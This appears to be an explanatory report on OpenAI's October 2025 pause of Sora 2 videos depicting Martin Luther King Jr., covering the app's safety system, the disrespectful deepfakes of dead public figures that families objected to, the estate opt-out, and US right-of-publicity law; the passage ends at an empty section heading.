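# OpenAI's October 2025 pause on Sora 2 videos of Martin Luther King Jr.

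## Sora 2's launch rules and the videos of dead public figures, 30 September to 15 October 2025

On 16 October 2025, OpenAI stopped its video generator Sora 2 from depicting Martin Luther King Jr., the American civil rights leader who died in 1968. King, Inc., which manages the rights to King's name, image and words, had asked for the pause, and both companies attributed it to "disrespectful depictions" by users, as Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune.

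OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. It turned a written description, or prompt, into a realistic video of about ten seconds with matching speech and sound. It came with an iPhone app, called Sora, in which users scrolled through one another's clips in a feed much like TikTok's. New users needed an invitation at first, but the app still reached a million downloads in less than five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), a post on the website of the University of North Carolina's law journals. Users could download clips and post them on other networks, so the videos soon reached people who had never opened Sora. OpenAI closed the app in April 2026.

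Many of the clips were deepfakes, realistic AI-made videos of real people doing or saying things they never did. OpenAI had listed the use of a person's likeness (their recognisable face, body and voice) without consent among the model's new risks, and had built much of the app's safety system around that risk.

### The safety system

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) is a short document of the kind that AI developers publish with a new model to describe its risks and safeguards. It sets out two rounds of automatic checks. Before Sora generated a video, classifiers, which are programs trained to sort content into permitted and forbidden, examined the prompt and any picture the user had uploaded, and refused the request if they found a breach of policy. After Sora generated the video, a second set of checks scanned the frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the audio.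 One of these checks was a "reasoning monitor", a separate AI model that OpenAI had trained to reason about its content rules and catch what the first round had missed. OpenAI set stricter thresholds for users who might be under 18 and for anything shown in the public feed. It also relied on users' reports, human reviewers and penalties for people who broke the rules.

Living people had the further protection of an opt-in rule, under which nobody could depict a person until that person agreed. To appear in Sora videos, users filmed themselves from several angles, recorded themselves speaking, and chose whether other people could use the result, according to an NPR report published by Michigan Public (2025). OpenAI called this a cameo. It later renamed the feature "character", the term now used in its launch-day safety post, *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). The owner of a cameo could withdraw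 permission at any time, and could see and delete any video in which they appeared, including other users' unpublished drafts. They could also leave standing instructions, for instance that their likeness should always wear a fedora.

The app rejected any uploaded picture in which it detected a face, to stop users from getting round the cameo with a photograph, according to a Mashable article quoted in Slashdot's *Sora's Controls Don't Block All Deepfakes or Copyright Infringements*. This made it harder to make a video of a neighbour but did not hinder videos of King, because the model could already produce a famous face and voice from a text prompt.

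The last layer applied to videos after they left the app. Downloaded clips carried a visible moving watermark, and every file contained C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of where media came from. OpenAI also kept internal search tools that could trace a clip back to Sora. Android Authority pointed out that users could easily crop out the watermark. Even an intact watermark only identifies a video as artificial, and the families who objected in October 2025 did not complain that anyone had been fooled.

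### The test results

OpenAI tested the second round of checks before launch and published the results in the system card. Testers collected thousands of prompts written to draw out forbidden material. OpenAI ran them through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, which tries to carry out any request, and graded the resulting videos. It then measured the share of unsafe videos that the checks blocked and the share of harmless videos that they let through.

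| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos let through |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with a likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

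In the extremism and hate category, the checks blocked about 968 of every 1,000 unsafe videos and missed about 32. They also wrongly blocked about 9 of every 1,000 harmless videos. These rates do not measure how much hateful material users saw, because the test prompts came from people trying to defeat the system and the figures cover only the checks on finished videos, leaving out whatever the prompt filter would have stopped earlier. OpenAI did not publish how often ordinary users tried such prompts, so nobody outside the company could convert the rates into a count of videos.

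More important for the King case, only one of the categories OpenAI measured covers a real person's likeness, and only in connection with nudity. No category covers videos that demean a real person in other ways, such as making them look drunk or foolish. Nor does any category cover whether Sora 2 refused to depict public figures, although OpenAI had tested this on an earlier product, the image generator DALL·E 3. For the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI checked whether the system refused or rewrote requests for public figures, and how often one appeared in the picture anyway. Red teamers (outside testers whom OpenAI engaged to attack Sora 2) did probe its likeness policies, but the Sora 2 card contains no figures for what they found.

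### The exception for "historical figures"

OpenAI wrote in the system card that Sora 2 would not make videos of public figures from text at launch, and that it would block any video showing a real person who had not consented through a cameo. In its launch-day post, OpenAI made the slightly weaker promise to "take measures to block depictions of public figures". It did not mention dead people in either document. King was a public figure and had recorded no cameo, so a reader of the system card would have expected Sora to block videos of him.

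At launch, Sora 2 did not refuse requests for videos of King. Within a week, OpenAI told PCMag that it allowed users to generate "historical figures" (Smith, 2025, *Zelda Williams says ‘stop sending me AI videos of Dad’*, Fortune). The company published no definition of the term and no list of the people it covered. In hindsight, the launch-day post hinted at this policy, because in it OpenAI undertook to block music that imitated "living artists", which leaves out dead ones.

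Reporters tested the limits of the exception. *You can’t libel the dead*, a TechCrunch article of 7 October, described an app full of videos of King, Franklin Delano Roosevelt and Richard Nixon, alongside entertainers such as John Lennon and the television host Alex Trebek. All Global News' rewrite of the article, a weaker source with the same title, reported that in TechCrunch's own tests Sora refused to depict the former president Jimmy Carter and the singer Michael Jackson but produced the comedian Robin Williams. If that is right, the date of death cannot have been the only criterion, since Jackson died in 2009 and Williams in 2014. The block on Jackson was also either incomplete or late, since Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* listed clips of him doing stand-up comedy among those circulating that week.

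Legal caution may explain why OpenAI required consent from the living but not for the dead. The TechCrunch article cited the Student Press Law Center as saying that libelling a dead person is not illegal, while a living person can sue. Ashkhen Kazaryan, a specialist in free-speech law whom Rowe interviewed for the Guardian, thought that OpenAI had to get consent from the living to avoid lawsuits, and that permitting the dead was "their way of dipping their toe in the water". This is an outsider's interpretation of the company's motives, and it leaves out the rights that heirs hold in some states, including California. OpenAI gave a different reason, that there are "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. It had made much the same argument six months earlier for a different product.

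### The opt-out of March 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI built a new image generator into ChatGPT. The company had tried to stop its older DALL·E models from depicting any public figure, but it now dropped that ban for adult public figures. OpenAI explained in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that users could depict public figures within limits on content such as violence, hateful imagery and erotica, and that figures who did not want to appear "can opt out". Under an opt-out, anyone may depict a person until someone entitled to object does so, which is the reverse of the cameo rule. OpenAI saw benefits for educational, historical, satirical and political speech.

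Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the reasoning at more length in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Jang argued that a blanket refusal always feels safest, but that it is hard to see all the harmless and useful things people never make as a result. Jang did not want OpenAI's staff to judge who was "important enough" to deserve protection, so the company set up an opt-out list open to anyone its models could depict. The developer and blogger Simon Willison quoted the new policy on the day it appeared and called it much more permissive than the DALL·E rule. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, he wondered whether there would be "a stampede of public figures" opting out.

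The argument has some force for historical figures. It is reasonable for a teacher to make a short film of Roosevelt at a microphone, or for a satirist to make one joking about Nixon, and a filter that blocked every dead politician would prevent both. But the March policy depended on the person depicted being able to object. Jang said people could "decide for themselves", which the dead cannot do, and neither Jang nor the addendum mentioned heirs.

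Compared with that precedent, Sora 2's launch rules were stricter for living people and looser for the dead. For the living, OpenAI replaced the opt-out with an opt-in. It said it had tightened its image-generation policies for Sora because of the greater realism and the addition of motion and sound. It announced no procedure for consent or later objection on behalf of the dead, although videos of them had the same realism, motion and sound.

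### The videos

Tatum Hunter and Drew Harwell of the Washington Post gave the fullest account of what users made, and other outlets quoted their report widely. One video altered King's "I Have a Dream" speech so that he made monkey noises, a racist insult, according to People of Color in Tech's *MLK And Malcolm X’s Daughters Slam AI Depictions Of The Dead* (2025), which cited the Post. Axios described another in which King stumbled through a speech. Other videos paired him with Malcolm X, the Black nationalist leader assassinated in 1965. They showed the two men wrestling, and Malcolm X making crude jokes and talking about soiling himself, according to the Post's report, which Nusca quoted in Fortune's technology newsletter.

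Several videos alluded to how a person had died. Kobe Bryant, the basketball player, appeared aboard a helicopter like the one whose crash killed him and his daughter in 2020. Steve Irwin, the Australian conservationist, fought the stingray that killed him. A clip styled as police body-camera footage showed the singer Whitney Houston apparently drunk. Milder videos showed the physicist Stephen Hawking doing tricks in his wheelchair and the rappers Tupac Shakur and the Notorious B.I.G. in a cage match. In *Unfortunately, People Are Still Using AI to Resurrect Dead Celebrities*, Carroll wrote that the videos in the Post's report ranged from apparently well-meant tributes to racist material.

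Sora 2's safety system allowed depictions of these people, so it could have blocked the videos only for what they showed them saying or doing. A check for hateful content probably should have stopped the altered King speech, but OpenAI has not explained whether its classifiers missed the video or its definition of hate didn't cover it. The Bryant clip was harder to catch. A scan of its frames would find a man in a helicopter, with no blood or forbidden words, and recognizing the cruelty requires knowing that the man is Bryant and that he died in a helicopter crash. OpenAI had acknowledged in the system card that some misuse is "contextual" and that judging it takes additional information. Cameos partly solved this problem for living people, because a cameo's owner could watch the video, supply the context and delete it, but nobody could do this on behalf of Bryant or King.

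### The families' objections

Zelda Williams, an actress and director and Robin Williams's daughter, was the first relative to draw wide attention. "Please, just stop sending me AI videos of Dad," she wrote on Instagram. Most reports date the post to Monday 6 October, though Axios puts it on Tuesday. She addressed the people who made the clips and sent them to her, and did not name OpenAI. She asked them to stop doing this "to him and to me, to everyone even", and said her father would not have wanted it.

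Zelda Williams objected to the videos partly because of grief and harassment, and partly because of what they do to a body of work. She argued that people's legacies were being reduced to a rough likeness of face and voice that passed for good enough, so that strangers could use the dead as puppets for a few likes. She also rejected the idea that any of this was "the future" and described AI as a poor recycling of the past (full text in Mouriquand, *Robin Williams’ daughter Zelda Williams on AI deepfakes of her father*). During the 2023 Hollywood actors' strike, she had already criticised attempts to train models to recreate actors "who cannot consent, like Dad".

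Bernice King, a lawyer and King's daughter, responded on X the next day, Tuesday 7 October. "I concur concerning my father," she wrote, above a link to an article about Williams's post. "Please stop." Blavity reproduced the message with that date, and TheWrap's *Martin Luther King Jr.’s Daughter Co-Signs Zelda Williams’ Plea* also placed it a day after Williams's post, which supports the Monday date for the first post. Bernice King's message, like Williams's, made no demand of OpenAI. By the time of the pause, she had also called the use of her father's image "demeaning, disjointed", as quoted by Gutierrez.

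Ilyasah Shabazz, a daughter of Malcolm X, objected to the videos of her father and questioned the developers' conduct. The Post's report opened with her not wanting to look at the videos, according to the extract in Ground News' *How OpenAI videos of dead celebrities are leaving their families horrified*. She called it "deeply disrespectful and hurtful" to see his image handled so carelessly when he had devoted his life to truth. She then asked why the developers had not shown the consideration they would expect for their own families.

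Kelly Carlin, the daughter of the comedian George Carlin, said on the social network Bluesky that she was getting emails every day about AI videos that used her father's likeness, and that the effort to fight them was "overwhelming, and depressing". An opt-out rule, unlike an opt-in one, lets anyone depict a person until somebody objects, so the family has to find the videos and object to them. Relatives like Carlin were already doing this, but they had no formal way to get their objections acted on. Nusca wrote that the family of the television painter Bob Ross was also unhappy.

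### The "recently deceased" rule of 8 October

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned in a blog post the weekend before that the rules would keep changing. He told users to expect "some good decisions and some missteps" and promised to fix the missteps quickly. The first change to the rules on dead public figures came on Wednesday 8 October, the date given in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips*. OpenAI announced it in statements to reporters, in which a spokesperson repeated the point about free speech and then said that public figures and their families should have the final say over the figures' likenesses. An authorised representative or estate owner of someone "recently deceased" could ask OpenAI not to use that person's likeness in "Sora cameos".

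This extended the March 2025 opt-out to some dead people, through their representatives. It protected them much less than the cameo system protected the living, who were kept out of Sora by default. An estate had to learn of the problem, establish its authority and file a request, and users could keep making the videos until then. The statement did not cover videos that people had already made and posted elsewhere. Its use of "cameo" was also odd, because a cameo was a recording that a living user made of themselves, and Robin Williams and King had never made one. OpenAI presumably meant any depiction in Sora, since the promise would otherwise have been meaningless.

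The bigger difficulty was the word "recently". The spokesperson first offered control to public figures and their families with no time limit, then offered a remedy only to the families of people who had died recently. Axios noted that OpenAI did not clarify how recent a death had to be. Bryant had been dead for five years, Robin Williams for eleven and George Carlin for seventeen, and their representatives could not tell from the statement whether a request would succeed. Malcolm X had been dead for sixty years and King for fifty-seven, so the new rule did not cover them in any ordinary sense of "recently".

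## The pause and the estate opt-out, 16 October 2025

Eight days after offering an opt-out to the families of the "recently deceased", OpenAI blocked videos of King and extended the offer to every estate. It acted after Bernice King and a mutual acquaintance approached Altman privately.

### The approach to Altman

Bernice King already belonged to the AI Ethics Council, which Altman co-chaired. The council grew out of meetings that Altman held in spring 2023 at Clark Atlanta University, a historically Black university. John Hope Bryant, an entrepreneur and the founder of Operation HOPE, a nonprofit that promotes financial literacy, arranged the meetings. Bryant and Altman announced the council that December, and Operation HOPE (2023) named Bernice King among the first four people to join. In the same press release, the nonprofit announced a $500,000 grant from OpenAI, the company's first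 to a community organisation.

The council's purpose is to advise on AI's effects on "underserved and historically excluded communities", according to Operation HOPE's page about it. Its published aims give it no authority over OpenAI's products. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution described the council's task as offering ethical guidelines, and reported that it had not launched six months after the announcement.

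Bernice King gave her account on a podcast hosted by the pastor T.D. Jakes, released on Martin Luther King Jr. Day, 19 January 2026. She recalled discussing the videos with Bryant and suggesting that they go straight to Altman. TheGrio's *'There is power in your influence'* quotes her as saying "let's just reach out". People on social media wanted her to speak out, but she chose to use her "influence inside", which she thought "made a tremendous difference". She said OpenAI "didn't necessarily do it" but had not thought in advance about the guardrails it needed.

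Bernice King's one public statement, the "Please stop" message of 7 October, was addressed to the people making and sharing the videos. She took her request to OpenAI privately. In the full conversation, *Bernice King on Martin Luther King Jr.'s Legacy* (2026), she linked this choice to her father's method of nonviolence, in which negotiation comes before marches and other direct action. She thought people had forgotten that part of the civil rights movement.

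Operation HOPE said in its own statement that it and the council had been "honored to serve as a bridge" between King, Inc. and OpenAI, and that the council existed for exactly this kind of dialogue. This fits Bernice King's account, though neither mentions a council meeting or gives a date for the first contact. The council probably helped because one member and one co-chair could easily take the complaint to the other co-chair, Altman, who also ran OpenAI.

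### The joint statement

OpenAI's newsroom account posted the joint statement on X late on Thursday 16 October. The statement is only a few sentences long, and The Christian Post's *OpenAI blocks user-generated videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at family's request* quotes nearly all of it. The wording matters because OpenAI did not publish a longer policy alongside it.

OpenAI wrote that it "has paused generations depicting Dr. King". Many headlines called this a ban. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. following a request* more carefully described it as a suspension that OpenAI seemed to intend to lift, although the company had not made that clear. OpenAI set no end date and did not say whether King, Inc. would have to agree before it lifted the pause. "Generations" means anything the model produces, so the block covered a respectful classroom film of King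 as well as the clips that had caused the complaint.

OpenAI acted "at King, Inc.'s request" after "some users" had made disrespectful depictions of King. It did not say that those users had broken its rules, or that its own launch rules had been a mistake. A decision made on request protects only the person named in it, so other families have to make their own requests. A ruling that the videos were unacceptable in themselves would have protected other dead people from similar treatment.

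The pause was to last while OpenAI "strengthens guardrails for historical figures". OpenAI did not describe these guardrails or give a date for them, and it still had not defined "historical figure". BBC's *OpenAI stops 'disrespectful' Martin Luther King Jr deepfakes* noted that users could still make videos of other famous dead people, and that videos of John F. Kennedy, Queen Elizabeth II and Stephen Hawking were in circulation. TheGrio later overstated what Bernice King had won, writing that OpenAI had halted videos of Martin Luther King Jr. "and other historical figures".

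OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures", but said that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over the use of their likeness. Under that wording, the family decides when the two conflict. OpenAI had used almost the same sentence on 8 October, as the fuller quotation in IBTimes UK shows, although some coverage presented it as a new concession.

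The more important change on 16 October was that OpenAI let any estate request an opt-out, however long ago the person had died. On 8 October, it had limited requests to representatives of public figures "who are recently deceased". The new statement referred only to "authorized representatives or estate owners", so the families of Malcolm X and George Carlin no longer had to wonder whether those deaths counted as recent. OpenAI did not promise to grant the requests, however. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) noted in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* that it was unclear whether OpenAI would consider requests case by case, or how it would distinguish a public figure from a historical one.

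OpenAI's statement repeated its wording from 8 October, which let an estate ask that a likeness "not be used in Sora cameos". This was odd because the disputed videos of King had come from text prompts, not cameos. The statement was also inconsistent, using the broad word "generations" for King and the narrower "cameos" for everyone else. Engadget paraphrased the offer as covering Sora videos in general, but an estate's lawyer would still have wanted the broader word in writing.

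In the last line, OpenAI thanked Bernice King for "reaching out" and Bryant and the council for "creating space for conversations like this" (Valinsky, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained*, CNN).

### What the statement left undone

The pause stopped only new videos. UATL's *In the age of AI, MLK Jr. has a disturbing new life* (2025) reported that people could still find the old ones across social media six days later, including clips of King stealing from a grocery store, running from the police and buying jewellery while shouting, "This was my dream all along." OpenAI could not delete videos from TikTok or X. It could have promised to remove them from Sora's own feed, or to help estates trace copies with the internal search tools it had described at launch, but the statement contains neither promise.

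OpenAI also did not explain what would happen to the likenesses of dead people with nobody to speak for them. No Film School's *Sora 2 Bans Celebrity Deepfakes After SAG, Bryan Cranston Complaints* pointed out this omission. Henry Ajder, a specialist in generative AI, told the BBC that many of the dead lack "well known and well resourced estates". He did not want society to accept a "free-for-all" over everyone who dies without being very famous.

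Even where heirs exist, it was unclear which of them could request an opt-out. OpenAI said that "families" should have control but invited requests from "authorized representatives or estate owners", who may be different people. A widow may own the rights while the children are sent the videos, or siblings may disagree about what their father would have wanted. This caused no trouble in the King case because Bernice King was his daughter and, for this purpose, also spoke for King, Inc. OpenAI did not say what proof of authority it would accept from anyone else.

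The statement also gave no form, address or deadline for a reply. An unnamed executive at a Hollywood agency had told The Hollywood Reporter that no formal opt-out process existed and that attempts had been "slow and cumbersome", a remark repeated in The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora*. But the law firm Mishcon de Reya welcomed the offer in *Deepfakes of the deceased* and wrote that its team had successfully asserted these rights for others. That is encouraging for families who can hire a law firm, but it doesn't show how others would have fared.

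### Who should have to ask

Most critics of the statement objected to the opt-out itself, because it left the work to bereaved families. The screenwriter Alex Hirsch accused OpenAI of letting users play with dead celebrities' bodies "until their families beg you to stop", in a reply quoted by PC Gamer's *OpenAI stops itself from generating 'disrespectful' Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes*. The A.V. Club reported that Rob Rosenberg, a former executive at the television network Showtime, similarly called the company's approach to copyright a "false bargain" in which anyone who fails to opt out gets the blame.

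An opt-out also comes too late for the person whose treatment prompts it. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's website, notes that users had already abused King's image in countless videos by the time OpenAI invited requests. Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR in a report carried by The Public's Radio that the relevant laws vary by state and may not cover deepfakes, so there could be "little legal downside to just letting things ride" until someone complained.

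There is a reasonable case for letting estates opt out instead of requiring consent first. Most people in history have no estate or anyone living who could give permission, so requiring consent for every dead person would exclude Cleopatra, Napoleon and nearly everyone else a teacher might want to show. For many people who died more recently, finding the right heir would be slow and costly, and a company in doubt would probably block depictions of them. Under an opt-out, these people remain available, and only families who object have to act.

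This is a good argument against requiring consent for everybody, but it does not apply to King. His rights belong to a company with a well-known name, which OpenAI could have contacted before launch. OpenAI could have required consent only for people who died within a fixed period. A period of seventy years, which is how long heirs in California hold rights in a public figure's likeness, would have protected King, Malcolm X and Robin Williams and left Franklin Roosevelt, who died in 1945, available to anyone. OpenAI's rule of 8 October did use date of death, but to restrict which families could object, and the company never asked for anyone's consent in advance.

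OpenAI was prepared to move towards consent for fictional characters, though the blog post announcing this did not mention dead people. In *Sora update #1*, the same 3 October post that warned of "missteps", Altman promised the characters' owners "more granular control" over their use in Sora. The new system would be "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", with additional controls, and owners would be able to forbid the use of a character altogether. Altman said he had heard from many rightsholders who liked the idea of "interactive fan fiction", and he planned to share some of Sora's revenue with those who took part.

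After 16 October the position was roughly this:

| Subject of the video | Rule at launch | Rule after the joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Living people | Opt-in, through a cameo | Opt-in, through a cameo |
| Copyrighted characters | Opt-out by the owner | Moving towards opt-in, as Altman promised on 3 October |
| King | Allowed | Blocked |
| Other dead public figures | Allowed, with no announced way to object | Opt-out by the estate |

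Owners of cartoon characters could thus expect OpenAI to seek permission before using them, while King's heirs had to file an objection. The most likely reasons are commercial and legal. Studios have clear rights under federal copyright law and the money to enforce them, and OpenAI wanted them as partners. Estates rely on rights that vary by state. Estates could have become partners too. Megan Morrone of Axios suggested that, by including dead celebrities, OpenAI was showing families that they might earn money indefinitely from a relative's likeness, with OpenAI taking a share.

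Some reports blurred this difference. The Public's Radio carried a claim that Altman had announced changes letting rights holders opt into the depiction of "their likenesses". If that were true, an opt-in rule would already have covered the dead before the families complained, and the offers of 8 and 16 October would have made no sense. In the post, Altman mentioned likeness only as a comparison, referring to the cameo system that living people already had. OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters", which makes the post even easier to misread, because Altman meant fictional characters.

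### Access to Altman

Bernice King could reach OpenAI's chief executive through a friend who co-chaired a council with him, which very few bereaved people can do. Ilyasah Shabazz objected to videos from the same wave, some of which showed both women's fathers, but OpenAI named only King in its announcement. Ajder thought King's estate was right to complain, and the BBC reported Ajder as saying that the outcome "raises questions about who gets protection from synthetic resurrection and who doesn't". The $500,000 grant makes the relationship look even closer, but OpenAI pledged it almost two years earlier, and nobody has produced evidence that it affected the decision.

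In OpenAI's defence, its statement also offered every other estate the chance to request the same remedy, and dropped the time limit that would have excluded most of them. That change of wording supports Bernice King's claim on the podcast that her approach had "helped set the stage" for other historic figures. There is also some sign that a family could get protection without going through the council. By 8 October, according to IBTimes UK, Sora was refusing requests for Michael Jackson as possible violations of its content policy, which the outlet took as evidence that the new rule was already in effect. But OpenAI did not explain the Jackson block, and Jackson's estate has ample legal resources that other families may lack.

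OpenAI's offer to let other estates request an opt-out only partly addresses the charge of favouritism, because the company did not say how to make a request or promise any outcome. King, Inc. got a definite result, announced publicly nine days after Bernice King's first post. A published request form with a deadline for OpenAI's reply would have treated the other estates more equally.

### Satire and history

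Other critics worried that OpenAI had conceded too much. Graves (2025), in *OpenAI Announces New "Guardrails" for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*, sympathised with the King family but saw "an uncomfortable precedent" for free speech. Graves wrote that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, already would not show Musk at his current age or weight, and that President Trump could put heavy pressure on any AI company whose videos displeased him. Graves feared that half of the image generators would soon produce mockery only of Democrats and the other half would show no real people at all.

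These examples all concern living people, whom Sora's rules already protected unless they had recorded a cameo. The worry is stronger for dead politicians. OpenAI gave families ultimate control and announced no exception for satire, teaching or journalism, so the heirs of a disgraced president could apparently have him removed from Sora because of the disgrace that a biographer would want to show. An estate's interest in a person's reputation often differs from the public's interest in an accurate account of that person. The King estate has long guarded his image, voice and speeches, including through lawsuits, as UATL noted.

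Bernice King responded to the free-speech point on X on 17 October. She wrote that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech" and were "foolishness". She thanked OpenAI for its cooperation and hoped the episode would inspire "policies or at least guardrails" against inappropriate content, while leaving room for creative uses of the technology. PC Gamer's writer found it unbelievable that OpenAI had opened its defence of fake footage with free speech.

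A video of King making monkey noises seems to add nothing to public debate, but foolishness is a poor test for a general rule because much satire is foolish, often on purpose. Bernice King wrote that "many" of the videos fell short, so some may not have, and the pause blocked those too. A narrower rule against degrading depictions would have restricted less speech, but it would have required OpenAI to judge each video, which its automatic checks had already failed to do reliably for cases like the Bryant clip.

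There was little doubt that OpenAI could make this choice. The First Amendment restrains the government, so a private company can probably set its own rules for users, as *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* explains. The post also says it is unclear which limits OpenAI should have imposed at launch. A satirist whom Sora turned away could try a rival such as Google's Veo 3, so OpenAI's concession to estates was less serious than a legal ban would be. Satirists would lose that alternative if every large developer adopted the same rule.

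Protecting history is another reason for restrictions. Olivia Gambelin, an AI ethicist, called the block on King "a good step forward" and told the BBC that deepfakes of historical figures came too close to "trying to rewrite aspects of history". She thought OpenAI should have had protections from the start, instead of proceeding by "trial and error by firehose". Although a family's veto can block true but unwelcome scenes, an unrestricted generator can fill people's feeds with convincing scenes that never happened.

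Bernice King wrote in her post that her father "was a public figure, he was not an elected official", and that his image was "not public domain". A compromise based on that distinction would leave Kennedy and Nixon open to satire, because they held elected office, but require permission for King, Malcolm X or Robin Williams. The distinction would be awkward in King's case, because he shaped American politics more than most senators did. OpenAI did not adopt such a rule, and under the joint statement Nixon's heirs had the same right to request an opt-out as King's.

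## The law on a dead person's likeness, from the King estate's 1982 case to 2026

Bernice King's remark that her father's image was "not public domain" is partly a legal claim. If his heirs already had a legal right to control his image, OpenAI's pause gave them little more than a court might have ordered. Otherwise, the pause was a favour that OpenAI could withdraw.

Because libel law protects only the living, heirs who object to a video have to rely mainly on the right of publicity, which is the right to control the commercial use of a person's name and likeness. Courts treat this right as property, so it can pass to heirs, but each state decides whether it does, for how long and against which uses. Georgia law matters most for King, who lived in Atlanta, and much of it comes from a lawsuit his family brought.

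### The plastic busts

In 1980 James E. Bolen, whose father made plastic funeral accessories, decided to sell a plastic bust of King. He asked the King Center, the nonprofit that promotes King's ideals, to endorse it. The Center refused, but Bolen hired an artist to prepare a mould and advertised the bust in Ebony magazine at $29.95, promising that part of the price would go to the Center. He set aside 90 cents from each sale, but the Center's board would not take the money. He also placed a brochure, with photographs of King and excerpts from his speeches, in 80,000 newspapers.

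The Center sued at the end of December 1980, with King's widow, Coretta Scott King, who administered his estate, and Motown, which owned the rights to several of his speeches. By the time the federal trial court ruled, Bolen had sold about 200 busts. The court stopped him from using the Center's name and the copyrighted speeches but let him keep selling the busts, because King had not exploited his own likeness commercially while alive. The federal appeals court found no Georgia precedent and referred the question to the state's highest court.

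In *Martin Luther King, Jr., Center for Social Change v. American Heritage Products* (1982), the Supreme Court of Georgia held that public figures in the state have a right of publicity, and that this right survives death and passes to heirs even if the person never made money from it. The court reasoned that the right would be worth less to the living if it ended at death, and that strangers had shown no good reason why they should profit from a death. In explaining why the person need not have made money from the right, the court observed that a minister might refuse to sell his image because doing so would harm his ministry. It said that protecting only people who had signed deals for posters and T-shirts would put "a premium on exploitation".

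This was a broad victory, and the court set no date on which the right expires. Georgia's right of publicity still came entirely from court decisions, with no statute behind it, when the Digital Media Law Project's *Georgia Right of Publicity* described it. But the ruling has limits that matter for AI videos:

- The wrong consists of using someone's name or likeness without consent and "for the financial gain of the appropriator".
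- The judges confined the decision to public figures who were not public officials, leaving presidents and senators for another day. Bernice King drew the same line in her post of 17 October 2025.
- Bolen did not raise a free-speech defence, so the court had little to decide about one. It did say that the right was "not absolute", and cited a case in which a New York court had allowed a novel and a film about an episode in Agatha Christie's life.
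- A public figure's damages equal the value of the use to the person who made it. A video that humiliates King but earns its maker nothing would produce almost no damages on that measure.

Justice Charles Weltner agreed that Bolen's conduct deserved a remedy but objected to the new right. He imagined a child who wins $25 at a school art fair for a bust of King. The local paper prints a photograph of it, the school sells replicas to pay for library books, and finally a company markets copies. Every stage involves money, so Weltner thought "financial gain" could not separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. The objection fits Sora even better, because an unpaid user and a commercial company made each video together.

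In a law-review article, Bloomgarden (2013) argued that King's heirs had cared more about profit than about spreading his ideas, and that their broad right of publicity had become "a formidable barrier". The institute that held the rights of another civil rights leader, Rosa Parks, sued the retailer Target over goods that bore her image or concerned her life. In 2016, the federal appeals court that had referred the King case to Georgia's judges rejected the claim because Michigan's constitution protected the goods as free speech, according to Harvard Law School's *Eleventh Circuit rejects publicity rights claim for Rosa Parks*.

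### California, New York and other states

California's older rule resembles Georgia's. For 70 years after a person's death, heirs can sue over the unauthorised use of the person's name, voice or likeness on goods or in advertising, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill AB1836* (2024). The rule did not cover films, plays and other "expressive works" unless the claimant could show that the use amounted to an advertisement, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill. It therefore would not have applied to an insulting video that advertised nothing.

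Assembly Bill 1836 closed much of that gap from 1 January 2025, nine months before OpenAI released Sora 2. It covers digital replicas, meaning realistic computer-made versions of a person's voice or likeness. Anyone who produces, distributes or makes available a digital replica of a dead personality in an audiovisual work or sound recording without the rights holder's consent owes at least $10,000, as Wolff explains in *California Expands Its Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law*. The heirs do not have to prove a commercial motive. The law has wide exceptions, including news, satire, parody, criticism, scholarship, and historical or biographical portrayals that are not presented as authentic recordings.

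New York gave heirs a right of publicity only in 2020, in a law that took effect in May 2021. The right lasts 40 years after death and covers people who lived in the state when they died. The law's rule on replicas applied only to "deceased performers", people who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. At first, a producer could avoid liability under this rule by adding a disclaimer that the heirs had not authorised the replica, according to Katten's *Fashion and entertainment professionals take note*. Sora's watermark might not have counted as such a disclaimer, because it did not mention heirs.

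New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stricter version of the state's law on 11 December 2025, eight weeks after the King pause, and it took effect that day, according to the law firm MSK. New York now prohibits the unauthorised use of a replica of a dead performer, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws* (2025). The legislature also widened the definition of a replica to include a real performance whose "fundamental character" someone has materially altered.

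The length of protection varies a good deal between states:

| State | Term after death | Rule most relevant to AI videos |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | No fixed limit | Use for financial gain |
| California | 70 years | Consent for replicas, even without a commercial motive, with wide exceptions |
| New York | 40 years | Consent for replicas of performers who lived in the state |
| Tennessee | 10 years, then for as long as commercial use continues | Consent for imitations of voice as well as likeness |
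| Indiana | 100 years | Use for a commercial purpose |
| Wisconsin | None under its statute, which protects the living | None for heirs |

Because of these differences, some of the families who objected to Sora had stronger claims than others. Robin Williams and George Carlin were entertainers who died in California, so their heirs probably had the strongest claims. Malcolm X lived in New York, where the statute covers only deaths since May 2021 and its rule on replicas protects only performers, so his daughters had almost no claim under that state's law. King's heirs were in between, with a right that never expires but applies only to uses for financial gain.

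### Free speech and the "transformative" test

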